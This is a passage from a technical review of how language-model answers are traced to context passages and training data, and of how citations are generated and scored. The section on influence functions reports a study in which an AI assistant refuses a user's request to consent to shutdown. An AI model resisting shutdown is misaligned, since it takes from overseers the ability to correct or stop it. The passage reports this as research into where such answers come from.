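These numbers don't show which copy the model used. Even if it took everything from the first, the scores would be equal, because the calculation treats interchangeable sources alike. The split is a rule for sharing credit, which is sometimes what people want. *MaxShapley* (2025) uses Shapley values to share credit among the sources of an AI search answer. It breaks the answer into key points, scores how well each source supports each point, and counts a point as covered by its best source. If two sources support one point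 with scores of 0.9 and 0.6, the better source gets 0.6 and the weaker one 0.3. Because these scores measure support, the result could be fair to two publishers without showing which page influenced the model.

### Giving duplicates no credit

Sengupta, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models*, object to crediting repetition at all. Five copies of an instruction shouldn't look five times as important as one. Their method, RISE, has nothing to do with the older image-masking method of the same name. It scores each unit of context by its conditional mutual information with the output:

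I(unit; output | rest of the context)

RISE scores each unit by how much it improves a prediction of the output, on average over many contexts, for someone who already has everything else. It then divides each score by the total so that the shares add up to one.

Sengupta and colleagues illustrate their aim with a traveller who asks three people the way to a café. A and B give the same directions, C gives different ones, and the traveller follows the directions from A and B. Sengupta and colleagues want A to receive most of the credit and B almost none. But if A and B are exact duplicates, each is recoverable from the other, and a corollary in the paper assigns zero to both. That corollary also contradicts their proposition that adding a redundant unit leaves the existing scores unchanged, since adding B reduces A's score from a positive value to zero.

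So RISE gives both copies of the warranty passage a score of zero, as leave-one-out does. Dividing by the total makes this worse, because if the shipping passage has even a slight effect, it gets nearly all the credit that goes to passages.

The experiments are small and mostly use GPT-2, a model from 2019. On 30 prompts with overlapping passages, RISE and leave-one-out scored the same on both measures. One measure was how much more the answer's likelihood fell after removing the two top-ranked units than after removing the two bottom-ranked ones. Both methods scored 3.79 on it, while attention scored −3.15. In a separate test on 20 examples, Sengupta and colleagues measured how much each method split credit among duplicates, with lower scores being better. RISE, which was designed to suppress this splitting, scored 0.50, better than plain removal at 0.73 but worse than attention at 0.29.

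They also show an example in which plain removal gives 92% of the credit to the user's question. They count this as a failure, but deleting the question does ruin the answer. To compare passages, an investigator can keep the question fixed and delete only passages, as Cohen-Wang and colleagues do.

### Copies in real documents

Long reports often give the same figure in a chart, in the text beneath it and again in the summary. Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *One Fact, Many Places*, examined 420 questions from two benchmarks of documents with text, tables and images. Each benchmark marks one or a few places as the evidence for an answer. In one benchmark, 19.5% of the test questions had an unmarked place that established a required fact by itself, and in the other, 28% did. The rate was highest for financial reports, at 14 of 26 questions. A language model did the annotation and two people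 checked a sample. They mostly found copies that the model had missed, so the true rates may be nearer a third, though that correction rests on only 15 questions per benchmark.

To measure the effect on ablation, they gave four models six pages of a document and covered the marked evidence with grey boxes. One model read only text, so a marker replaced the hidden lines. When the pages contained another copy of the fact, 76% to 94% of previously correct answers stayed correct. When the boxes covered every known copy, only 20% to 53% did. So for 41% to 56% of the correct answers, a test that masks only one place misses the answer's dependence on the fact. The shares that stayed correct were highest for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, the strongest of the four models.

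The experiment has 25 to 32 such answers per model, from documents the researchers selected. It failed its validity check for two models because too many answers survived even when the fact seemed to have no copy. On inspection, most of those facts were still visible somewhere, such as in a picture. These leftover copies let answers survive both masks, so they would make the measured effect too small.

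Yuan and colleagues distinguish whether an answer needs a particular region of the input, whether it depends on the fact stated there, and which region the model used. Masking one region tests the first, and masking every copy of the fact tests the second. If two regions state the fact, no combination of masks will show which one the model used.

They ran ContextCite on the same documents, and the results were much as expected from the arithmetic for the warranty passages. With a copy present, the marked text block scored about a third as high as such blocks did when the fact appeared only once, and its average rank fell from 2.7 to 13.0. The combined score of all the copies was about the same as a single block's normal score. Individual scores were unstable, correlating at only 0.46 between runs with 64 and 128 ablations, so these averages are more trustworthy than the ranking for any one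 answer.

Copies also distort tests of other systems. On questions with a copy on another page, four search methods returned an adequate page first 13 to 24 percentage points more often than their benchmark scores indicated. When Yuan and colleagues counted copies as valid citations, 11% of the pairwise rankings among 65 competitive systems reversed. Copies could also make EVICT, a safeguard that masks the region a model cites and withholds the answer if it doesn't change, withhold correct answers. If the cited region were always the marked evidence, EVICT would withhold 86% of one model's correct answers to questions with copies, compared with 16% of its correct answers to questions without them.

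One remedy is to find the copies first and mask them together. Yuan and colleagues had a model write down the fact in the masked region and check other blocks of text for the same fact. Masking everything this detector found had 78% of the effect of masking all the annotated copies, for each of the three models compared. But when searching the documents as a whole, the detector found only about 55% of the pages with copies, below the researchers' target of 70%.

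### When the model already knows the answer

A fact stored in the model's parameters acts like an extra copy of the evidence, one that remains even when every copy in the context is masked. If "two years" is just as likely with an empty context, and no combination of passages changes its probability, the warranty passage now gets zero from the Shapley value as well as from leave-one-out.

*How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (Trinh, Zhu and Szyller, 2026) begins with an example from software documentation. A passage explains that a certain command works in version 1 of the data-handling library pandas. If the model already knows this, the passage gets a low score, and a system that discards low-scoring passages would throw away the evidence a programmer needs to check the answer.

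Nobody outside the developers knows exactly what a commercial model learned in training, so Trinh and colleagues added knowledge themselves by fine-tuning (further training) Llama-3-8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B on a collection of cybersecurity texts. Fine-tuning raised accuracy on multiple-choice cybersecurity questions, asked without any context, from 42.2% to 76.6% for Llama-3-8B and from 53.8% to 96.8% for Qwen3-8B. The researchers could then give the original and fine-tuned versions of a model the same context and compare the attribution scores.

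The WMDP-Cyber++ dataset has 1,987 questions. Each context contains three passages from the texts used for fine-tuning and three from held-out texts. GPT-4o chose the most relevant passages. After these were shuffled, it joined them into one readable document while keeping track of each passage's source.

To test whether a method had found useful passages, they measured the original model's accuracy with no context, with the full context, with only the method's top k passages, and with everything except those. Two ratios follow:

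utility = (accuracy with top k only − accuracy with no context) / (accuracy with full context − accuracy with no context)

removal impact = (accuracy with full context − accuracy without top k) / (accuracy with full context − accuracy with no context)

The base-model context attribution score is the square root of their product. TracLLM, which repeatedly halves the context and keeps the more influential parts, scored highest in seven of nine combinations of model and k. Its top three passages gave Qwen3-32B the full benefit of the context, for a utility of 1.00, but removing them eliminated only 44% of that benefit. The other three passages evidently contained much of the same information, so redundancy within the context affects this experiment too.

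For their main result, Trinh and colleagues compare how each method ranks the passages before and after fine-tuning. They measure the similarity of the two rankings with rank-biased overlap, which gives the most weight to agreement near the top and equals 1 for identical rankings.

| Method | How it scores a passage | Llama-3-8B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ContextCite | Linear fit to random ablations | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.56 |
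| AttriBoT | Fast approximation of leave-one-out | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.47 |
| TracLLM | Effect of a passage alone or of its removal | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.37 |
| TokenShapley | Shapley-style values from similarity of internal states | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.46 |

Two unrelated rankings of six passages would have an overlap of about 0.3, so several of these overlaps are close to chance. The three methods that use the probability of the response also gave lower scores after fine-tuning. TokenShapley's scores barely changed, which is unsurprising because it measures how similar the model's internal states are, not what happens to the response.

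The usual measures don't detect the problem. On a separate question-answering dataset, ContextCite had a linear datamodeling score of 0.97 with Llama-3-8B, which means it predicted the effects of ablations almost perfectly. A method this accurate can still give a supporting passage a low score when deleting the passage has little effect.

Trinh and colleagues combine their usefulness score and the ranking overlap into an attribution preservation score, the harmonic mean of the two. They argue that a faithful method should give a passage the same importance whether or not the model has already learned its content. This is doubtful for causal attribution, because if the model can answer without the passage after fine-tuning, the passage has less effect and its score ought to fall. That lower score would not mean the passage is irrelevant. Some of the instability may also be unrelated to what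 the model has learned. The experiment has no comparison model fine-tuned on unrelated texts, and since all six passages were relevant, small differences could easily reorder them.

Trinh and colleagues also tried to use the scores to tell whether a passage's influence came from the context or from the weights. They converted each method's scores into labels, treating passages with little effect as already known. On questions that only the fine-tuned model could answer without context, the best method labelled 52% of passages correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. This result is discouraging but not conclusive, because the correct label records whether a passage came from the fine-tuning texts, and a model may still use a passage whose content it has seen before. The researchers also devised their own rules for converting scores into labels, and those rules may partly explain the failure.

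They propose testing attribution methods with their dataset and measures before using them, and developing methods that estimate the contribution of the model's weights as well as that of each passage. Their approach requires fine-tuning a model, so it suits people who design methods better than someone who wants to explain a single answer. A quick first check for that person is to run the question with an empty context. If "two years" is still likely, a low score for the warranty passage doesn't show that the passage is irrelevant. The model could have answered from memory, but it may still have used the passage when it was there.

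This check can mislead when an assistant is told to answer only from its passages. Once the warranty passage is removed, the assistant may decline to answer, as the model in *In RAG We Trust?* did with off-topic passages, even if it learned the warranty period in training. The passage would then get a high score because it allowed the assistant to answer, and the score would not show whether the figure came from the passage or from training.

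### Unnatural prompts

Ablation also depends on how a model responds to unusual input, such as an article with half its sentences missing or a page partly covered by grey boxes. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021) calls an input out-of-distribution when it doesn't come from the distribution of the model's training data. Its example is BERT, an older language model, trained to label single words as positive or negative. To explain a label, an investigator replaces the word with a mask token and sees how the output changes. The model never learned a label for the mask, so its output for the mask reflects whatever bias it happens to have. If that bias is towards "positive", a positive word will seem to have made little difference.

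The same paper considers the reply that a model trained on such inputs would be a different model. The present model's response to a shortened context is still a fact about the present model. It shows that the deletion changed the answer, but not that the answer changed because of the missing information, which is what readers usually take an attribution score to mean.

The objection also matters less for some deletions than for others. Retrievers routinely return different numbers of passages, so a context with two passages instead of three is ordinary. Deleting single sentences can leave pronouns without their nouns, and turning down the attention to a single token, as Liaw and colleagues do, can put the network in a state that no text would produce. Deleting whole passages is therefore safer when it gives enough detail.

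The best way to check whether answers change only because a masked page looks odd is to remove a similar amount of irrelevant text. When Yuan and colleagues masked random lines with the same total area as all the copies of a fact, only 4% to 10% of answers changed. In a further test on three models, they masked the marked evidence and then extended the mask. Adding random blocks changed the survival rate by less than five percentage points, while adding the copies their detector had found lowered it by 42 to 48 points. The odd look of a masked page therefore explains little of the effect, although random blocks disturb the text less than gaps in the middle of a relevant argument. An investigator can run the same control on a single answer by deleting irrelevant sentences of about the same length as the source in question.

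## Tracing an answer to training data

If the assistant still answers "two years" with an empty context, no passage can account for the answer, which leaves the training data as the source. Researchers either estimate how the answer's probability would change if a given text had been weighted slightly more heavily in training, or search the training data for the answer's wording.

### Influence functions

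Since retraining the model without each text in turn would cost too much, an influence function estimates the result from the finished model. Statisticians developed the idea in the 1970s, and Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, write it like this:

influence of z on f = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, z is a training example, L is the model's loss on z, and f is the quantity to explain, such as the log-probability of "two years".

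The gradient ∇L(z, θ) gives, for each parameter, how fast the loss on the example would rise if that parameter increased. Training moves the parameters the opposite way, hence the minus sign. The gradient ∇f(θ) gives how fast the log-probability of the answer would rise with each parameter. The Hessian, H, is a table of second derivatives that describes how sharply the average training loss curves as the parameters move. Multiplying by its inverse accounts for the rest of the training data. The parameters shift a long way in directions where the loss is nearly flat, but barely shift where it curves sharply, because even a small move there would spoil the fit to other examples.

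Suppose a model has only two parameters, a and b, and a training example pushes both up by 1. The log-probability of the answer rises by 2 per unit of a and by 1 per unit of b. Without the Hessian, the influence would be 2 + 1 = 3, mostly through a. If the loss has a curvature of 10 along a and 0.5 along b, the Hessian divides each term by its curvature, and the influence becomes 2/10 + 1/0.5 = 2.2, nearly all of it through b. Dividing this by the number of training examples gives the estimated effect of adding one more copy of the example, and reversing the sign gives the estimated effect of removing it.

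For a model with 52 billion parameters, the Hessian would have about 2.7 × 10²¹ entries, far too many to store or invert. The formula also assumes that training has reached a single best set of parameters. Developers usually stop before that point, and many sets of parameters may fit the data equally well, in which case the Hessian may have no inverse. Researchers therefore substitute a simpler matrix that always has an inverse. Even then, a program has to compute ∇L separately for every training text it considers.

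Grosse and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, used an approximation called EK-FAC, which treats the network's layers as independent and builds each layer's part of the matrix from two much smaller matrices. They applied it to four models with 810 million to 52 billion parameters. The previous record was 300 million. In one test, a user asks an AI assistant to consent to being shut down, and it refuses. For the smallest model, the 20 most influential texts shared short strings with the refusal, such as "continue" and "existing", but had little to do with its subject. For the largest, the most influential text was a science-fiction scene in which a computer called Hal pleads with the crew to stay. Influence also depended strongly on word order, and a text had significant influence only if phrases related to the prompt came before phrases related to the answer.

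The refusal came from a larger, fine-tuned assistant, so these results concern what made such an answer likely in a pretrained model, not why the assistant gave it. Retraining models to check the estimates would have taken too much compute. Grosse and colleagues instead compared the estimates with the effect of adjusting a trained model to fit an example better while keeping its parameters and outputs close to their original values. They did this for models of up to 810 million parameters, and left open how well such an adjustment represents real training.

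### Checking the estimates by retraining

Later studies did retrain models and often found only a weak match, according to the review of earlier work in *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026). Part of the difficulty is that two training runs on the same data produce different models if the randomly chosen starting parameters or data order differ. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) fix both in *MAGIC*, so they can ask how a particular model would have turned out without certain texts.

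Their method gives each training example a dial, wᵢ, set to 1 if the example counts in full and 0 if it is absent. It then works backwards through every training step to find how the output responds to each dial:

predicted f after removal = f with all the data − sum of ∂f/∂wᵢ over the removed examples

A single calculation can predict the effect of removing any part of the training data, but only for one answer. Ilyas and Engstrom tested it on the instruction tuning of Gemma-2B, a small open model from Google. They dropped random 1% subsets of the data, retrained, and got a rank correlation of 0.97 between predicted and actual losses, while existing methods did no better than guessing. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) extends the approach to many answers at once.

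Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison with 400 retrained copies of GPT-2 in their paper on *Bergson*, a software library for data attribution. The scores are linear datamodeling scores, this time for removals of training data.

| Method | What it uses | Score |
|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | Every step of the training run | 0.98 |
| SOURCE | A few saved stages of the run | 0.39 |
| EK-FAC | The final model | 0.26 |
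| TrackStar | The final model, with compressed gradients | 0.18 |

They also tried MAGIC on a model with 7 billion parameters, which they fine-tuned on 130 million tokens, mostly from text related to biosecurity. Removing the 10% of tokens with the highest scores and retraining raised the loss on biosecurity questions by 0.062, compared with 0.003 for a random 10%. This confirms that the top-scoring tokens mattered as a group, which is a much weaker result than predicting the effect of each text.

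All of these successes are in fine-tuning, where the run is short and the model has already learned most of what the task requires. In *MathaMAGICal*, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) trained small models from scratch on web text and arithmetic. Over the 30,518 steps of a full run, the derivatives grew by about half a percent per step until 44.7% of the scores were no longer finite numbers. Capping the derivatives kept the scores finite, but they predicted the effects of removal barely better than chance, at 0.17 to 0.22. The corresponding figures over windows of 100 steps were 0.86 to 0.99.

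Even accurate scores applied only to the run that produced them. When Lee and colleagues changed the random seed, the batch size or the optimiser, the new ranking of the same blocks of text had a correlation of at most 0.09 with the old one. Patterns by type of text did carry over to other runs. The model solved none of 200 test problems after all the worked examples were deleted partway through training, but solved 148 after the same amount of text was deleted at random. A statement such as "worked examples taught the model this skill" is therefore much safer than one that names a particular page.

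Checks like these take a lot of computation. *LoRIF* (2026) used 2,550 training runs of the smallest GPT-2 to measure the effect of removing 50 examples one at a time, because it averaged over 50 seeds. The retraining in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) took about 5,700 GPU-hours. Nobody could repeat such experiments on a leading commercial model at a reasonable cost.

### Does an answer have a few responsible documents?

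Estimates by Grosse and colleagues suggested that a model's answer depends on more than the short list of documents people usually expect. On their scale, an influence of 1 means that adding another copy of a text would multiply the probability of the whole answer by about 2.7. Values above 0.1 were rare, and no text reached 1 for the eight answers they plotted. The top 1% of texts accounted for 12% to 52% of the total positive influence, but they scanned millions of texts, so that 1% was still tens of thousands.

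Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, tested the expectation by deleting training text. They trained a GPT-2-type model on Wikipedia and identified the facts it had learned, such as that Warsaw is the capital of Poland. For each fact, they deleted every sentence they could find that named both entities, as well as sentences that named only one, unless that name was very common. They then trained a second model on the remaining text. Among 3,221 facts with enough coverage in Wikipedia, the share the model got right fell only from 20.5% to 17.3%.

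The small fall is the net result of larger losses and gains. The first model answered correctly on about 660 of the facts. The second got 261 of these wrong, but it got about 160 right that the first had got wrong. Those gains arose partly because deleting one capital removes a wrong answer for other countries. Sindlinger and colleagues trained each model only once, so some of the losses and gains are probably due to chance. Still, the second model was right on about 400 of the original 660 facts, even though nearly every sentence that could have stated them directly had been deleted. The name matching used to find those sentences may have missed some. A model can also reach the right answer through related facts, or because that answer is common for that kind of question.

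The results for grammar were different. The largest model preferred correct uses of words like "anymore" in 86% of test pairs. Deleting the sentences that contained the construction from the training data reduced this to 54%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. So that ability depended on an identifiable, though very large, set of texts.

For the facts that only the first model had learned, Sindlinger and colleagues also examined the ten Wikipedia sentences with the highest estimated influence. Only 19% mentioned both entities, while 66% mentioned just one, for example Paris without France. Some were fragments like "Buenos Aires, October 23.", which they attribute to a normalisation step that favours very short texts. These lists come from approximations that did poorly in the GPT-2 comparison, so it is hard to tell whether the model learned from such sentences or the method picked the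 wrong ones, a problem the deletion experiment doesn't have.

*Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests attribution methods on Qwen3.5-4B fine-tuned on made-up functions and rules. Only the documents written for the test could have taught the model the answers, so it is known which documents a method should find. With one document per function, EK-FAC ranked the right document first 70% of the time. With 50 differently worded documents per function, only 45% of those documents were in its top 50. TRAK, a popular method, fell from about 90% to below 10%.

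Yu and colleagues trace much of the failure to the loss. If a model gives a token the probability p, then

gradient of the usual loss = (1 − p) × gradient of the negative log-odds

When a model gives a token a probability of 0.99, the usual loss keeps only a hundredth of the signal from that token, even if it is the one that states the fact. Repetition probably makes this worse, because a model trained on a fact 50 times predicts it confidently in every document. Switching to log-odds and counting only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document raised recall by 35 to 72 percentage points, depending on the method. On a separate benchmark of real facts, removing the documents ranked highest by EK-FAC with both changes and then retraining reduced accuracy by 46% at the largest removal, compared with 30% for standard EK-FAC.

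It is therefore reasonable to expect a short list of training documents for a rare fact that only a few documents state, particularly if the model learned it in fine-tuning, but not for common knowledge. If a thousand retailers' pages give the same warranty term, deleting any one of them changes almost nothing, just like deleting one of two identical passages from the context. The assistant may also answer "two years" because many products have two-year warranties, in which case no document about this product is responsible.

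### Matching the answer's wording

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) publishes the training data of its OLMo models, so people can search it for the words of an answer. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that does this for OLMo-2-32B-Instruct across 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens.

OLMoTrace starts by finding every stretch of the answer that occurs word for word in the training data and isn't part of a longer match. Stretches can't run across a full stop or a line break. Comparing the answer with every document would take too long, so Liu and colleagues prepare an index that sorts every position in the data by the text that follows it, much as a dictionary sorts words. To find the longest match from a given point in the answer, the program looks up where the text from that point onward would fall in the index. The longest match is always with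 one of the two neighbouring entries.

It then multiplies the overall frequencies of the tokens in each stretch and keeps the stretches with the lowest products, which tend to be long and to contain unusual words. The number kept is 5% of the answer's length in tokens, or 23 for a 458-token answer. It retrieves up to ten documents for each stretch, merges overlapping stretches for display, and ranks the documents by how many distinctive words they share with the question and answer. The search takes about 4.5 seconds on average and needs no graphics processors. GPT-4o rated 63% of the top-ranked documents relevant.

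The merging can mislead readers. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) points out that a merged highlight may show a passage that never appears as a whole in the training data.

A match shows that the words were available to the model during training, but not that the matching document led to the answer. In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, OLMo writes that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World's Fair, and the system finds the same words in several documents. The model might have learned the fact from any of them, or from differently worded pages that the search can't find. In another example, OLMo solves a competition problem, and one line of its arithmetic turns up in the training data. The model may have remembered that line or worked it out. Only removing the matching text and retraining would show whether it mattered. Liu and colleagues warn against treating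 matches as causes of an answer or as evidence for its claims. A long, unusual match is unlikely to be a coincidence, but if several documents contain it, the match doesn't show which one the model learned it from.

Matching also misses sources that the model has reworded. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports that renaming variables in code breaks long matches into short ones that many files share, so the true source no longer ranks first. The matched words also may not be the part of the answer that needs explaining. When *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) traced moral judgements by OLMo-2-32B, 86% of the matched tokens were in the model's intermediate reasoning and about 1% were in the decision. The decision is presumably much shorter than the reasoning, which would explain some of the difference.

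### Who can trace an answer

Estimating influence and matching text both require the training data, which most developers of leading models don't publish. MAGIC also needs the intermediate states of the training run. Quirke and colleagues note that for open models such as Llama and Qwen, where only the final parameters are available, investigators can apply methods that follow the training run only to their own fine-tuning. A shop that fine-tuned an open model on its product manuals could therefore estimate which manual the model learned the warranty term from, and check by retraining without it. A customer using a commercial assistant can do neither, and has to rely on the sources the assistant cites.

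## How systems attach citations and how support is scored

A citation lets the reader check a statement against its source. If the shop's assistant cites passage 1 for "two years", the customer can open that passage and compare. How often such checks succeed depends partly on how the system produced the citation. *Citation Failure in LLMs* (Buchmann and Gurevych, 2025) distinguishes three approaches. A system can write citations along with the answer, choose evidence first and write from it, or find sources in a second step after the answer is written.

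### Writing the citation with the answer

The model receives a question, numbered passages and an instruction to cite them. It writes the answer and its citation markers in a single pass, so each marker is generated as a token or two and can be wrong like any other. The model may write 2 instead of 1, or cite passage 7 when there are only three. Yu, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *C2-Cite*, suspect that this happens because bracketed numbers are mostly placeholders in training text. They replace each marker's vector with the average of the vectors for the words in its document, and train the model to pick the marker whose content fits. Their best version improved citation quality by 5.8% on average over the strongest earlier method.

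DeepMind's GopherCite (2022) wrote a quotation along with its answer. Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026) recount in *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* that its training used a separate model to score whether each quotation supported the claim. Some current interfaces also return exact quotations. Anthropic's Citations feature, for example, returns the passages from the supplied documents that are meant to support each statement. This prevents invented quotations, but a real quotation can still fail to support the statement next to it.

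Ablation can supply the training signal instead. In *SelfCite* (2025), Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues train a model to prefer citations that pass two deletion tests. Removing the cited text should make the statement less probable, and keeping only the cited text should leave it about as probable as before. Adding the two effects gives

reward = ln P(statement | cited text only) − ln P(statement | context without the cited text)

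In the earlier example with three passages, "two years" had a probability of 0.20 without the warranty passage, and the fitted formula predicts 0.88 with that passage alone. The reward for citing the warranty passage would therefore be about ln 0.88 − ln 0.20, or 1.5. The reward for citing the shipping passage would be about −1.5. This method requires no hand-labelled citations, but the reward has the same weaknesses as ablation. It falls to zero when the context holds a second copy of the cited passage, or when the model would have given the answer from memory.

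### Choosing the evidence first

Here the model receives the same question and passages, but it first selects passages or quotations and then writes each statement from them. Errors occur mainly during selection. The model can overlook a passage and so fail to cite it, or it can select a quotation without a nearby qualification. If it selects "The warranty runs for one year" but omits the next sentence, about buying a second year, the customer gets an incomplete answer with an accurate citation. The model can also write something that the selected text doesn't support. These systems are slow because they usually call the model several times per answer.

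OpenAI's WebGPT (2021) collected extracts while browsing the web, then wrote an answer that cited them. People compared its cited answers, and their preferences served as the reward in training.

Shen, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Transparentize the Internal and External Knowledge Utilization in LLMs with Trustworthy Citation*, let a model use its parametric memory as evidence alongside documents, as long as it labels what comes from memory. In one example, the model must name the capital of the country where the Treaty on European Union was signed. It first quotes a document that places the signing in Maastricht, in the Netherlands. It then writes its own reference, stating that the capital of the Netherlands is Amsterdam, and gives it a confidence of 0.8. The label lets a reader see that no document supports this second step.

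### Finding sources afterwards

A system can also attach sources to a finished answer, sometimes after correcting it. RARR, published in 2023, searches for evidence about each claim in a draft and revises claims that the evidence contradicts. The search looks for text that resembles the draft, so the system can wrongly cite a passage that covers the same subject but doesn't establish the claim. The search may also find a good source for a claim the model wrote from memory, which is one way post-rationalised citations arise.

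In *CiteFix*, Maheshwari, Tenneti and Nakkiran (2025) repair a model's citations after it has written them, checking each one against the retrieved articles. One version of their method compares keywords and meaning, another uses a fine-tuned similarity model, and a third uses a small language model. The overall accuracy of their commercial system rose by a relative 15.46%, enough to take a system from 70% to about 81%. They suggest that this could let them switch to a model that costs about a twelfth as much.

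Other systems need no search because they use signals from inside the model. *Reading Citations from Attention*, an anonymous manuscript, describes a method that selects in advance the attention head that best follows the supporting sentences. The model then writes an answer without being instructed to cite. The program adds a citation to a statement only if that head's attention was concentrated on a few source sentences rather than spread out.

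### What counts as support

The usual standard for support comes from Rashkin and colleagues' *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (2021). A source supports a statement if it is correct to say, "According to this source, the statement holds." They define this first for sentences that make sense by themselves, then extend it to sentences that depend on context. For example, a reader has to interpret "It lasts two years" as "The warranty on this product lasts two years" before comparing it with a passage.

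The standard doesn't require the source to be right. If the shop's page misstates the warranty, an answer that repeats the mistake is fully supported.

Applying the standard by hand is slow, so researchers usually automate it. One option is an entailment model, a network trained to decide whether one text follows from another. Given the cited text and the statement, it returns 1 if the statement follows and 0 if it doesn't. Another option is a general-purpose language model with written instructions. Leung and colleagues give the model the statement and the full content of the cited page, and instruct it to check whether the specific facts, numbers and dates appear there, whether they agree, and whether anything contradicts them. Missing information counts as a failure.

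A second prompt tests only whether the page is relevant. In their example, a report cites a calculus textbook for the claim that a Taylor series is a finite sum of terms. The textbook is relevant because it covers Taylor series, but it doesn't support the claim because it defines the series as an infinite sum.

### Citation recall and precision

Once each statement has a verdict, two measures summarise the verdicts for the whole answer. Gao, Yen and colleagues introduced the common versions of these measures in 2023 with ALCE, a benchmark of three question sets. The expected answers are short summaries of several passages in one set, long explanations in another, and lists of correct answers in the third.

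Citation recall is the share of statements that follow from the passages cited for them, taken together. A statement without a citation scores zero. For n statements,

recall = (1/n) × sum of φ(text cited for statement i, statement i)

where φ is the 1 or 0 from the entailment model.

Citation precision is the share of citations that are attached to a fully supported statement and aren't superfluous. A citation is superfluous if it doesn't support the statement by itself and the statement's other citations are sufficient.

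Suppose the assistant writes four sentences, with the warranty, shipping and returns passages numbered 1 to 3:

| Statement | Passages cited | Fully supported | Citations that count |
|---|---|---|---|
| The warranty lasts two years. | 1 | Yes | 1 of 1 |
| It starts on the date of purchase. | 1 | Yes | 1 of 1 |
| Orders arrive within five days, and customers have 30 days to return them. | 2 and 3 | Yes | 2 of 2 |
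| The two-year warranty covers accidental damage. | 1 | No | 0 of 1 |

Recall is 3/4, or 0.75, and precision is 4/5, or 0.80. The F1 score combines them as a harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × 0.75 × 0.80 / (0.75 + 0.80) ≈ 0.77

The third statement needs both passage 2 and passage 3, so both count even though neither supports it alone. If the assistant had also cited the shipping passage for the first statement, recall would have stayed the same and precision would have fallen to 4/6, or 0.67. Two copies of the warranty passage would both count, unlike in a leave-one-out test, because either copy is enough.

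Other benchmarks use the same names for different calculations. In the scheme that *Reading Citations from Attention* adopts, GPT-4o awards half a point for partial support, and a citation counts if it supports any key part of its statement. An uncited sentence gets full marks if it only introduces or connects other sentences. Passage 1 supports the two-year part of the fourth statement, so recall would rise to 0.875, precision to 1 and F1 to 0.93. The manuscript reports F1 scores of 82.7 to 86.4 out of 100 on this scale, which are not comparable with ALCE scores. These scores measure only support, not the faithfulness that the manuscript's title claims.

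### Citing during or after writing

Saxena, Padia and colleagues (2025), in *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation*, compared citing while writing with citing afterwards, almost entirely on Llama-3.1-8B. They adapted four datasets so both approaches could run on each. ALCE and LongBench-Cite contain questions about short and long documents, REASONS contains sentences from scientific papers, and FEVER contains short factual claims.

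Their correctness score is also a harmonic mean of precision and recall, but it compares the citations with the dataset's list of correct ones. Citing a passage that supports the statement but isn't on the list counts as an error. Coverage is the share of listed citations that appear in the response. The table gives their results for the two most closely matched methods, which both use retrieval.

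| Dataset | Correctness, during | Correctness, after | Coverage, during | Coverage, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALCE | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.62 |
| LongBench-Cite | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.58 | 0.78 |
| REASONS | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| FEVER | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.75 |

Citing after writing gave higher coverage than citing while writing on all four datasets, but higher correctness only on ALCE, and only slightly. With more elaborate methods, citing afterwards had a much larger advantage on ALCE, with a correctness of 0.42 against 0.21 and coverage of 75% against 37%. On FEVER, the elaborate method that cites while writing never cited a wrong source and reached a correctness of 0.94, but its coverage was only 27%. One of the elaborate methods reasons step by step and the other searches repeatedly, so the timing of citation may not explain the gaps.

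Two librarians experienced in checking AI citations also rated 100 examples for each method and dataset. They found every claim properly backed in 78% of the answers with citations added afterwards and in 69% of the others. Saxena and colleagues recommend adding citations afterwards for high-stakes uses. The librarians' ratings favour that advice, but the matched comparison supports it only for readers who care more about finding all the listed sources than about avoiding wrong ones.

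Some of the numbers are also hard to interpret. The paper defines coverage in almost the same words as recall, yet reports different values for the two. On ALCE, citing afterwards without retrieval scored 0.88 with perfect precision, and adding retrieval lowered the score to 0.34. The drop contradicts the paper's conclusion that retrieval brought the largest improvement on every dataset, but may be an artefact of how the test was adapted.

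### Right answers with incomplete citations

A low recall score can mean that the answer was wrong or that it was right but poorly cited. Buchmann and Gurevych distinguish these cases. In their example, a user asks when a coup took place in the capital of the Democratic Republic of the Congo. One document says that Kinshasa is the capital, and another reports a coup in Kinshasa on 28 March 2004. If the model answers "1960", no citation could support that answer. If it gives the right date but cites only the report of the coup, the citation is incomplete because the reader still has to establish that Kinshasa is the capital.

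Researchers tested 18 models on questions with about 20 documents each, and scored the citations only where the model had answered correctly. The datasets list the documents needed to answer each question, so the scoring needed no automatic judge. When one document contained all the evidence, every model with at least 3 billion parameters cited it more than 95% of the time. When the evidence formed a chain across two to four documents, GPT-5.2 cited 87% of the necessary documents and Llama-3.1-8B cited 54%.

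Models most often cited the document that contained the answer and left out those for earlier links in the chain, although they had evidently found the information, since they answered correctly. For the chained questions, citations were more complete when the relevant information seemed to have been in the training data, even though the model would then have less need of the documents.

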